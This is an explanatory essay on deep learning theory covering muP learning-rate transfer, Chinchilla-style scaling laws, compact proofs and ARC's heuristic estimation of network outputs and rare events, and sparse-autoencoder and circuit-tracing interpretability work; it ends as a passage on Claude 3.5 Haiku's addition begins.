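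The comparison was also biased, according to *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024). The muP model had a separate learning-rate rule for each layer and several constants tuned at small scale, while the standard model had one learning rate for everything. When both had these advantages, the standard starting weights did better. A standard model with 15.3 billion parameters beat a muP model with 26.8 billion. The standard model still used a constant learning rate for the embedding and a rate proportional to $1/n$ elsewhere, so this result is much stronger evidence against muP's starting weights than against its learning rates.

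Not every setting transfers. *Tensor Programs V* excludes dropout and weight decay, which limit overfitting, because the right amount of each depends on both the size of the model and the quantity of data. The best size for the starting weights also didn't transfer well between networks of different depths.

### How a small model can be a good guide

Yang and colleagues pointed out a puzzle in their result. The small model has to be wide enough for its best settings to match the large model's, but if it were so wide that its loss matched too, nobody would need the large model. The best settings must therefore stabilise at much smaller widths than the loss does, and infinite-width theory doesn't explain why. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under $\mu$P* (2025) shows that the best learning rate approaches a definite limit as linear networks get wider, but this is of little use if they approach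 the limit slowly.

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, work out how quickly the best hyperparameters must converge as width grows for tuning a small model to be worthwhile. Suppose the best loss at width $n$ is about $n^{-\alpha}$ above its infinite-width value, and the best hyperparameter setting is about $n^{-\beta}$ from its own limit. The loss is roughly quadratic near the best setting, so a small error in the setting raises the loss by about the square of that error, or $n^{-2\beta}$. For large computing budgets, tuning a small model is better than tuning the large one directly exactly when $\beta > \alpha/2$. If both exponents are 1, for example, a model of width 256 has a loss gap of about 1/256, ignoring constant factors, but using its best learning rate in a huge model raises that model's loss by only about 1/65,536.

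MuP doesn't guarantee this condition. Ghosh and colleagues trained small muP networks on an artificial task and found that the best learning rate shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192. A rate tuned on a narrower network would have been clearly worse than the best rate for the wider ones.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that, in language models, most of the fall in loss comes from weight changes in a few directions per layer. In transformers of increasing width, these directions reduced the loss by nearly the same amount at every width, while the remaining directions contributed more in wider models. If the few main directions largely determine the best learning rate, a small model is enough to find it. Ghosh and colleagues present this explanation as a conjecture supported by experiments. The main directions mostly improved predictions on easy examples, and the remaining ones on hard examples.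 A small model may therefore be a good guide to the learning rate but not to how a large model will handle the hard examples that make it worth training. With Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, the fall in loss was spread over many more directions.

### When the rules work for other reasons

Two studies found that muP works in language models even though its assumptions do not hold for most of training. The theory assumes that each update is well aligned with a layer's inputs, while the weights remain nearly random relative to those inputs. The effect of an update should then grow with width, so muP makes updates smaller in wide networks. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) measured this alignment during the training of language models with up to a billion parameters. The assumption held only briefly. After that, updates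 of the same relative size had about the same effect in narrow and wide networks.

Weight decay then corrects muP's mistake, if engineers strengthen it as they lower the learning rate $\eta$. The usual version multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. Once this shrinkage balances the growth from training, the size of an update relative to the weights is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. Suppose a network becomes 16 times wider and muP divides $\eta$ by 16. If $\lambda$ stays the same, relative updates become four times smaller, and the best learning rate transfers poorly. If engineers also multiply $\lambda$ by 16, relative updates are equal at both widths and transfer works. In that case, weight decay eventually cancels the scaling that the theory prescribes. Kosson and colleagues conclude that muP mainly makes early updates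 in wide networks smaller, and they could get much of its benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start of training.

In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) compared muP with a standard setup that uses one learning rate proportional to $1/n$. They tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between the two setups. Nearly all of muP's advantage came from the embedding's learning rate. Raising this rate made the standard setup about as good as muP, and lowering it in muP made training unstable again. This fits the linear example, in which a rate low enough for the output weights leaves the input weights almost unchanged.

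The evidence against muP at larger scale comes from Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*. They used mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. They found the best learning rate for models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters trained on different amounts of data, and fitted a formula:

$$\eta \;\propto\; N^{-0.22}\, D^{-0.35}$$

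Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the best learning rate by about 0.60, and increasing the data tenfold multiplies it by about 0.45. The researchers then trained models of 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with this formula and once with an extended version of muP. The formula gave better results at both sizes. At the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with the formula and 42.2 per cent with muP.

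In these models, separate learning rates for different parts brought almost no benefit, which seems to conflict with the importance of the embedding in Kalra and Barkeshli's experiments. The architecture may explain part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues used a normalisation step inside attention that many recent models include. The runaway growth that muP should prevent did not occur with this step, but it reappeared when they left the step out of their calculation. Engineers may therefore have already removed some of the problem that muP solves. However, Zhou and colleagues tested only mixture-of-experts models, and their extension of muP to depth, data and weight decay combined rules from several papers, any of which could have been at fault.

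### The Chinchilla curve

MuP helps an engineer choose settings but doesn't predict how good the model will be. For that, researchers use scaling laws. The best-known version comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models for a 2022 paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and fitted the formula

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

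$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. The other terms are the costs of having a finite model and finite data. The published values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$. Chinchilla, the model they trained to test their conclusions, had 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens, so

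$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

A model would have a loss of 1.94 if it gave the correct next token a probability of about 14 per cent every time. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The same formula gives it a loss of 1.99, although it took about as much computation to train as Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that companies had been building models that were too large for their data, and Chinchilla did outperform Gopher.

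In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a chart in the paper and found that the published values fitted them poorly. The stated uncertainties were also so small that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. Their own fit had $E = 1.817$, $A = 482.0$, $B = 2085.4$, $a = 0.348$ and $b = 0.366$. For Chinchilla, the two fits compare as follows:

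| | Published in 2022 | Corrected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with unlimited parameters and data | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Cost of finite size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Cost of finite data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Improvement from ten times as much data | 0.078 | 0.043 |

The totals are close, but the corrected fit predicts little more than half the benefit from additional data. A curve can therefore be accurate near the models it describes and still be a poor basis for deciding what to add next.

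In 2026, researchers still routinely use such curves. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, trained their models on about 120 billion tokens and used a power law to estimate the loss at 500 billion. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reliably calculate the exponents in advance from the data and the architecture. Some researchers attribute the exponents to the structure of the data and others to the way networks store features, and recent work suggests that the optimiser matters too. Until theorists settle what determines the exponents, an engineer who changes the data or the design has to fit a new curve.

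### Average loss and single skills

The loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, which makes it very regular but also means it can hide large changes in particular skills. Suppose a model needs a certain skill for one token in 100,000. If learning the skill reduces its loss on those tokens from 5 to 0, the average loss falls by 0.00005, which is too little to detect on a scaling curve.

The way people score a skill can also make steady progress look sudden. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, succeeds on 0.6 per cent of questions. At 90 per cent per token, it succeeds on 35 per cent. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that such scoring explains many reports of abilities seeming to appear suddenly in large models. Scoring each token separately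 can make the measured progress smooth again, but users still need the whole answer to be right.

In its technical report on GPT-4, also from 2023, OpenAI reported accurately predicting some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computation, but said that other abilities remained hard to predict. On one task, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

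In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho analysed existing data to estimate how common such problems are. Performance followed a predictable curve in only 39 per cent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. The percentage depends on the tasks and models in the collection, so it isn't a general rate. Still, an engineer can't assume that a given skill will improve predictably as the loss falls.

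The GPT-3 test shows the same thing on a small scale. The muP model had a lower loss than the model with the original settings, and it was better at picking sensible endings for short passages (72.0 per cent correct against 66.7). But it did worse at supplying the last word of a passage after seeing several examples (74.7 per cent against 77.1).

### The dispute over learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues presented muP and scaling laws as evidence that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. They compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Boyle's law for gases, which scientists discovered by measurement and explained only later. They compare the study of hyperparameters to the use of the Reynolds number in fluid mechanics. Engineers calculate it from a pipe's diameter and a fluid's speed, density and viscosity, and use it to predict whether the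 flow will be turbulent without tracking the fluid's motion. MuP likewise predicts how to change the learning rate without describing what the network learns.

Simon and colleagues concede that engineers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory has little influence on daily practice. They want learning mechanics to reduce the need for tuning, help people design datasets and give work on AI safety a firmer foundation. They also think the regularity of the loss strongly suggests a simple explanation.

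Lawrence Chan, who wrote *Quick Paper Review*, objected that the field had mostly produced more theory to explain results people already knew. He accepted muP as the main exception, but said that researchers could also derive such rules by experiment or from toy models. He added that the engineers he had spoken to had not found academic theory useful for language models. His most basic objection was that learning mechanics is not meant to discover the algorithms that a particular network has learned, so it could not be used to audit one rigorously.

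Chan is right that muP has simpler derivations. The linear network above shows why the layers need different learning rates, and Zhou and colleagues got better results from a fitted formula. But it is easier to choose the right toy model once you know the answer, and Yang derived the rules from a general theory of wide networks. Chan's point about usefulness is harder to accept in full, because Kosson and colleagues name several language models with published recipes that used variants of muP. They also note that configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used muP, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites an important muP paper.

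A few days later, Chan partly changed his mind in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had thought of muP as the achievement of one exceptional person, Greg Yang, but after rereading older papers he realised that Yang had built on the Google Brain group's mean-field work. Chan now thought that mean-field theory and Yang's work had progressed cumulatively and made testable predictions that proved correct in practice, and he said he would recommend both to mathematically inclined newcomers. He still considered it "far from established" that a theory will explain why networks generalise or which features they learn.

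muP correctly predicts that good settings can transfer from narrow networks to wide ones. Experiments by Kosson and colleagues and by Kalra and Barkeshli support this prediction but suggest that the theory's explanation for it is wrong for most of a language model's training. muP is therefore weaker evidence for learning mechanics than its practical success suggests.

Chan did not withdraw his objection about particular networks. MuP and scaling laws would lead to the same training choices whether a language model copied a name from earlier in the text or guessed it from context.

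## Estimating a network's average output without running it on samples

An average over inputs can be a fact about one particular network, which is what Chan wanted. For a given distribution of inputs, a trained network has a definite accuracy and a definite probability of producing any given output. These averages are over inputs with the weights fixed, whereas the mean-field calculations for untrained networks averaged over random weights with the input fixed.

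One way to find such a number is to prove it from the weights, and another is to run the network on random inputs and count. A third is to estimate it heuristically, working from the weights as in a proof but using default assumptions, which may be wrong, for steps that haven't been proved.

### What a short proof has to know

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, including Chan, tried the first way in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP layer, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible lists proves its exact accuracy. The average across the networks was 99.92 per cent. But each extra number in the list would multiply the cases by 64.

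All the networks had learned the same method. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number one smaller, then copies what it attends to. In the list 5, 9, 10, 3, the 10 gets about 77 per cent of the attention, so the network outputs 10.

Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to write shorter proofs, each of which guarantees a minimum accuracy:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions |
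|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 30 million | 16,000 |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers as one case | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |

The second proof relies on attention taking an average. Roughly speaking, two different smaller numbers can't harm the network's output more than the worse of them would alone, so the proof doesn't need to check every mixture. The third proof also uses the method the network learned. Numbers far below the largest get little attention whatever the last number in the list is, so the proof tests the most harmful of them and skips the rest. If the network fails that test, the proof counts the whole group as errors.

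A proof that skips cases needs a reason why they all come out the same way, and here the reason is a fact about how the network works. The last column of the table shows how much of the network each proof leaves unexplained, measured as the number of values still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were true.

Better understanding can also improve a guarantee without making the proof longer. When a proof bounds two quantities separately, it may have to allow for the same input number being 10 in one and 50 in the other, which weakens the guarantee. Gross and colleagues knew that some of the quantities barely changed with one of their inputs, and they used this to avoid most of this weakening. Without that step, the third proof guarantees only 34.9 per cent.

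The bigger obstacle is noise in the weights. The table of attention scores consists almost entirely of one pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, so a simple description of the table is very accurate. But the network produces this table by multiplying several matrices, each with its own small irregularities. A proof that simplifies each matrix separately has to assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

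For example, if 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 1, but a proof that doesn't use information about the signs must allow for 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and they suggest settling for estimates of the typical case. Their networks had only one layer, and errors have more opportunities to compound in deeper networks.

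### The price of sampling

Sampling avoids this problem because when a network runs on an actual input, its errors have their actual signs. It also doesn't require knowing how the network works. For a network that is right 99.92 per cent of the time, running it on 10,000 random lists gives its accuracy to within about 0.03 percentage points.

Rare events are much more expensive. If an output has probability $p$ and the network runs on $N$ random inputs, the typical relative error of the estimate is

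$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}{p} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

Estimating a probability of one in a million with a 10 per cent error requires $Np = 100$, or $10^8$ runs. With 100,000 runs, there is a 90 per cent chance that the output never appears, and the estimate would then be zero, the same as for an output that can never occur.

Rare outputs can still matter. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a model may run on far more inputs after training than during it, and that an attacker can deliberately search for inputs that produce these outputs.

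Both work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded the study of compact proofs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowing structure could help. Suppose a disastrous output requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million. Its probability is then $10^{-18}$. About three million samples are enough to roughly estimate the three probabilities, but seeing the disaster would take around $10^{18}$. This reduction depends entirely on knowing that the conditions are independent.

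### Presuming independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose to assume independence until someone finds a reason not to. If nothing is known about how $X$ and $Y$ are related, the default estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

Mathematicians already reason like this about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number near a million is prime with probability about 0.072. If every number below a million had this probability of being prime, independently of the others, there would be about 5,200 twin prime pairs. But when $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Smaller corrections in the other direction partly offset this, so the estimate rises by about 30 per cent, to 6,900. Primes are also more common among smaller numbers, and allowing for that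 gives about 8,250. The true count is 8,169, but nobody has proved even that there are infinitely many such pairs.

The same default fails badly for $x$ and $x+1$. It again predicts about 5,200 pairs of primes, but one of two consecutive numbers is always even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues therefore want an estimator that revises its answer when given arguments about how quantities are related. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no answer until it receives a valid proof, a heuristic estimator always gives its best guess.

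They list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and irrelevant arguments should not change its estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. A valid argument can make even a good estimator less accurate, because it may reveal only one of two correlations that cancel each other out.

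### Means and covariances

An estimator can start with the distribution of a neural network's inputs and work out an approximate distribution for each layer in turn. If a layer's inputs have means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and its weights are $W$, then its weighted sums have exactly the means $W\mu$ and covariance matrix $W\Sigma W^{\top}$.

The next step is ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero. The estimator treats the sums as Gaussian, as they nearly are in wide random networks. Take a neuron whose sum $z$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $P$ be the probability that $z$ is positive and $g$ the height of the standard bell curve at $\mu/\sigma$. Then

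$$\mathbb{E}[\text{relu}(z)] = \mu P + \sigma g, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{relu}(z)^2] = (\mu^2+\sigma^2)P + \mu\sigma g$$

For two different neurons, a cheap approximation to the new covariance is

$$\text{Cov}\big(\text{relu}(z_i),\text{relu}(z_j)\big) \approx P_i P_j\,\text{Cov}(z_i,z_j)$$

The two-neuron network that computes the gap between its inputs shows why covariances are needed. If the difference $x$ between the inputs follows a standard normal distribution, the neurons $\text{relu}(x)$ and $\text{relu}(-x)$ each have a mean of 0.399. Their product is always 0, because they are never active together, but treating them as independent would give it a mean of $0.399^2$, or 0.159.

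The sums $x$ and $-x$ have a covariance of −1. From this, the low-compute formula estimates a covariance of −0.25 between the neurons, so the estimated mean of their product becomes $0.159 - 0.25 = -0.091$. This is closer to zero than 0.159, but the mean can't be negative because the product can't be. The formula is the first term of an infinite series. Adding the second term changes the estimate to −0.011, and the full series gives exactly 0.

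Assuming independence gives the network's output a variance of 0.68, when the true value is 0.36. If a ReLU neuron in a later layer received this output, the estimate of that neuron's mean output would then be wrong, because a ReLU's mean output depends on the variance of its input.

### Higher cumulants

Means and covariances describe a Gaussian distribution completely, but ReLU makes the activations non-Gaussian. Statisticians describe the difference with cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order cumulants are the covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from being Gaussian.

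Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are independent coin flips with values 1 or −1, and $Z$ is their product. Any two of the three are independent, so all the covariances are zero and a covariance-based estimate of $\mathbb{E}[XYZ]$ is 0. The true value is 1, and only the third-order cumulant captures it. In the sparse parity task, the answer is the product of four inputs. Any four of these five values are independent, so an estimator would need a fifth-order cumulant to detect the dependence.

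The computation needed to track cumulants grows quickly with their order. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, 32,896 distinct variances and covariances, about 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants, and about 183 million distinct fourth-order cumulants.

### Random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, show that the method can be worth the compute when the weights are random. Their networks are pure MLPs with Gaussian inputs, and each weight has the usual starting variance of $2/n$, where $n$ is the width. The estimator uses one network's actual weights, but the results describe its average error over many random networks.

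In such a network, two different neurons typically have a covariance of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. At width 256 this is about 0.06, and for neurons with a mean of zero, the second term of the covariance series is 2 per cent of the first. The first term alone is therefore accurate for pairs of different neurons. It would be inaccurate for a neuron's variance, because a neuron correlates perfectly with itself. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances exactly. When they removed this step and a related correction, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

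With cumulants up to order $K$, the mean squared error falls as $1/n^K$. Wu and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks of fixed depth, their best method needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling when the target error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions. They tested ReLU networks experimentally, using about 17 billion samples to estimate the true averages.

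At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the method began to do worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Its error grows with depth, unlike sampling error. In narrow networks, higher cumulants sometimes made the estimate worse. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

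The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. Using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, they estimated probabilities near two in a million with a relative error below 30 per cent. Sampling would need about six million runs to be that accurate.

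The presumption of independence suits random weights because nobody has selected them for anything. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* notes that a randomly initialised network has no structure that must be supplied to an estimator. Training, by contrast, selects weights because of how their effects combine. In a network that has learned parity, a high-order correlation that one could safely ignore at random initialisation may be what produces the right answer.

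ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step in a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the estimator whenever training changes the weights, using "advice" about which higher-order cumulants to track. ARC expects this to be much harder and does not yet have a method for it.

### A conjecture about trained networks

ARC nevertheless conjectures that some estimator of this kind can match sampling on any network, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation may be as long and unreadable as the network itself. Only an algorithm has to use it, so the objection that a useful explanation must be short enough for a person to hold in mind doesn't apply. ARC calls such estimators mechanistic, meaning that they deduce the answer from the network's structure and don't assume that the inputs they try are typical of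 the rest.

The conjecture is bold because, as Wu and colleagues point out, it implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play. It is also hard to refute, since ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

The results on circuit discovery suggest that a good explanation might exist and still be too hard to find. ARC therefore hopes to build the explanation during training, with an amount of compute comparable to that used for the training. If this worked, ARC would estimate how often a model causes a catastrophe and train it until the estimate was acceptably low.

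### Rare outputs of trained language models

Wu and Hilton had already tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs in trained transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or pieces of Python code ending in a colon. For each kind and each model, they chose 256 tokens, each of which was the model's top prediction on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. They ran the models about 4.3 billion times to find the true probabilities, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

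Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that favours the rare output and then corrects for the bias:

$$\Pr(\text{output}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{output on } x]\right]$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution, and the last factor is 1 if the output occurs and 0 otherwise. If an input has a probability of one in a million under $p$ but makes up half the new sample, each success on it counts as only 1/500,000.

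Another method relied on the presumption of independence. It split the activations just before the final scores into two uncorrelated parts and paired the first part from each run with the second part from every other run. This turned 65,536 real runs into about four billion artificial ones. The last method fitted a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Both forms of importance sampling did better than the recombination method. The Gaussian fit was barely better than always giving the same answer. In these trained models, searching for inputs that triggered the rare output worked better than deducing its probability from an assumption about the activations.

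The search will not always succeed. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. Importance sampling would not help there, but treating the output as random would give a good estimate.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, explain that the recombination method has a weakness because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if $x$ is a standard normal variable, $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated even though $x$ determines $x^2$. Activations in language models also take extreme values more often than Gaussian variables do, and the method tended to overestimate the probabilities of rare events.

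Parulekar and Liu replaced the independence assumption with a series of easier steps. Their method estimates how often the activations get part of the way towards the rare output, then how often the ones that get that far go further, and multiplies the results. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat recombination in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because its errors were overestimates. The new method still assumes a particular distribution for the activations, so it may be biased too.

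Both studies concern a model's choice of a single token after inputs whose tokens are drawn independently of one another. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a company could block a dangerous token. The behaviour that worries them would take many tokens or a series of actions.

### From 10 parameters to 432

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks small enough to make the problem as easy as possible. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has done the most work on the networks that read a list of random numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest.

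The version for two numbers has 10 parameters and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC explained this network by dividing the possible inputs into regions where the output is a weighted sum, and checking each region. This predicted the error rate closely with a few calculations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. ARC also wrote a version by hand that is always right. After it reads both numbers, its two neurons hold $\text{relu}(x_1 - x_0)$ and $\text{relu}(x_0 - x_1)$, as in the network that computes a gap.

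ARC judges an explanation by how much surprise it leaves, measured in bits. For example, checking whether a weight is positive or negative adds one bit. The explanation of the 10-parameter network comes to about 40 bits, which ARC considers roughly as many as were used to choose the weights in training, so the explanation is complete by this standard.

The version for three numbers has 32 parameters and an accuracy of 98.5 per cent. Checking every region would no longer be an adequate explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and believes it more or less understands the network.

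For lists of ten numbers, the network has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, and is 95.3 per cent accurate. ARC found that one neuron approximately tracks the largest number so far, ignoring the latest one and counting negative numbers as zero. Several others compare the latest number with the largest number in a list that leaves one number out. This helps find the second largest, because leaving out the largest number changes the maximum. ARC extended the idea to a handwritten network with 22 neurons that is 99 per cent accurate.

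This explains only part of the trained network. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC could not interpret, and small errors in ARC's descriptions matter more as the neurons get more complicated. ARC therefore could not use what it had learned to estimate the network's accuracy as well as sampling does. Running the network on 10,000 random lists gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

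## Splitting a language model's activations into sparse features

ARC could not fully explain a network of 16 neurons because its connections were dense. Language models have far more neurons, and most of them respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually try to rewrite the activations as sums of features before looking for mechanisms. This is the main reductionist approximation of large models.

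### More features than neurons

The usual explanation for these mixed neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space with $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but far more if they can overlap slightly.

Three features can share two neurons, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

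$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\; 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\; -0.87)$$

A later neuron can read a feature's strength by multiplying each activation by the matching entry in that feature's direction and adding the results. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative values with zero removes the two false readings. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network can still detect both but reads them at half their strength. If all three are present at that strength, they cancel and every reading is zero.

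Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. This is plausible for language, because any one topic, such as rabbits, tax law or Python, is absent from most sentences. Features also interfere less in a large model, which has more dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically have an overlap of about 0.016, so 100 active features of strength 1 change the reading of another by only about 0.16. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn overlapping directions when their training data are sparse enough, but superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

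### A dictionary of directions

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the directions. Its training data are activations recorded while the language model reads a large amount of text. For each activation vector $x$, an encoder computes a strength $f_i$ for every feature in a large dictionary, and a decoder adds up the features' directions $d_i$ in those proportions:

$$f = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

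Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make the following total small:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much error to accept in exchange for using fewer features. Without the penalty, a large dictionary could reproduce the activations perfectly by copying the neurons, without explaining them. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the few largest strengths.

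Take three neurons with activations (2.5, 2.9, 1.8). Suppose the dictionary has a feature for French text with direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) and one for quotation marks with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the encoder gives them strengths 3 and 2 and all other features zero. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix}2.5\\2.9\\1.8\end{pmatrix} = 3\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.6\\0\end{pmatrix} + 2\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.1\\-0.1\\0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

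The last vector is the remainder. It makes up only 0.3 per cent of the activation's squared length, so the reconstruction is excellent by that measure. A neuron in the next layer with weights (5, −4, 0) nevertheless gets a total of 0.9 from the original activations and exactly 0 from the reconstruction, because all the information it uses is in the remainder.

The autoencoder produces features without labels, so researchers look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and guess what they have in common, or have a language model guess.

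### Replacing the MLP layers

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model but not how the next layer uses them. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, again using a few features from a large dictionary. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* tested transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as sparse autoencoders in sparsity, faithfulness and ease of interpretation.

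Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to all the MLP layers at once. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Each of their features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} D_{k\to\ell}\; a_k$$

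where $a_k$ lists the strengths of the features that read layer $k$, and $D_{k\to\ell}$ holds their directions for layer $\ell$. Putting these predictions in place of the real MLP outputs, and leaving attention as it is, gives a replacement model.

Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer research model and another for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
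|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

In the 18-layer case, the replacement model's top choice for the next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

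A match rate of 50 per cent is too low for studying the original model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt, adding back the missing part of each MLP output and fixing the attention patterns at their values in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

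From this version, researchers draw an attribution graph, which shows how the active features influence each other and the output. One feature's influence on another is the first feature's strength times the weight between them. For example, a feature with strength 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a later feature adds 3 to the later feature's total, which is exactly the sum of all such contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about a fifth. Researchers then group similar features by hand and test the result by changing those features in the original model.

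### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses these graphs to study Haiku's behaviour in a range of tasks. Addition is the clearest case because researchers can plot a feature's strength on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly which ones activate it.

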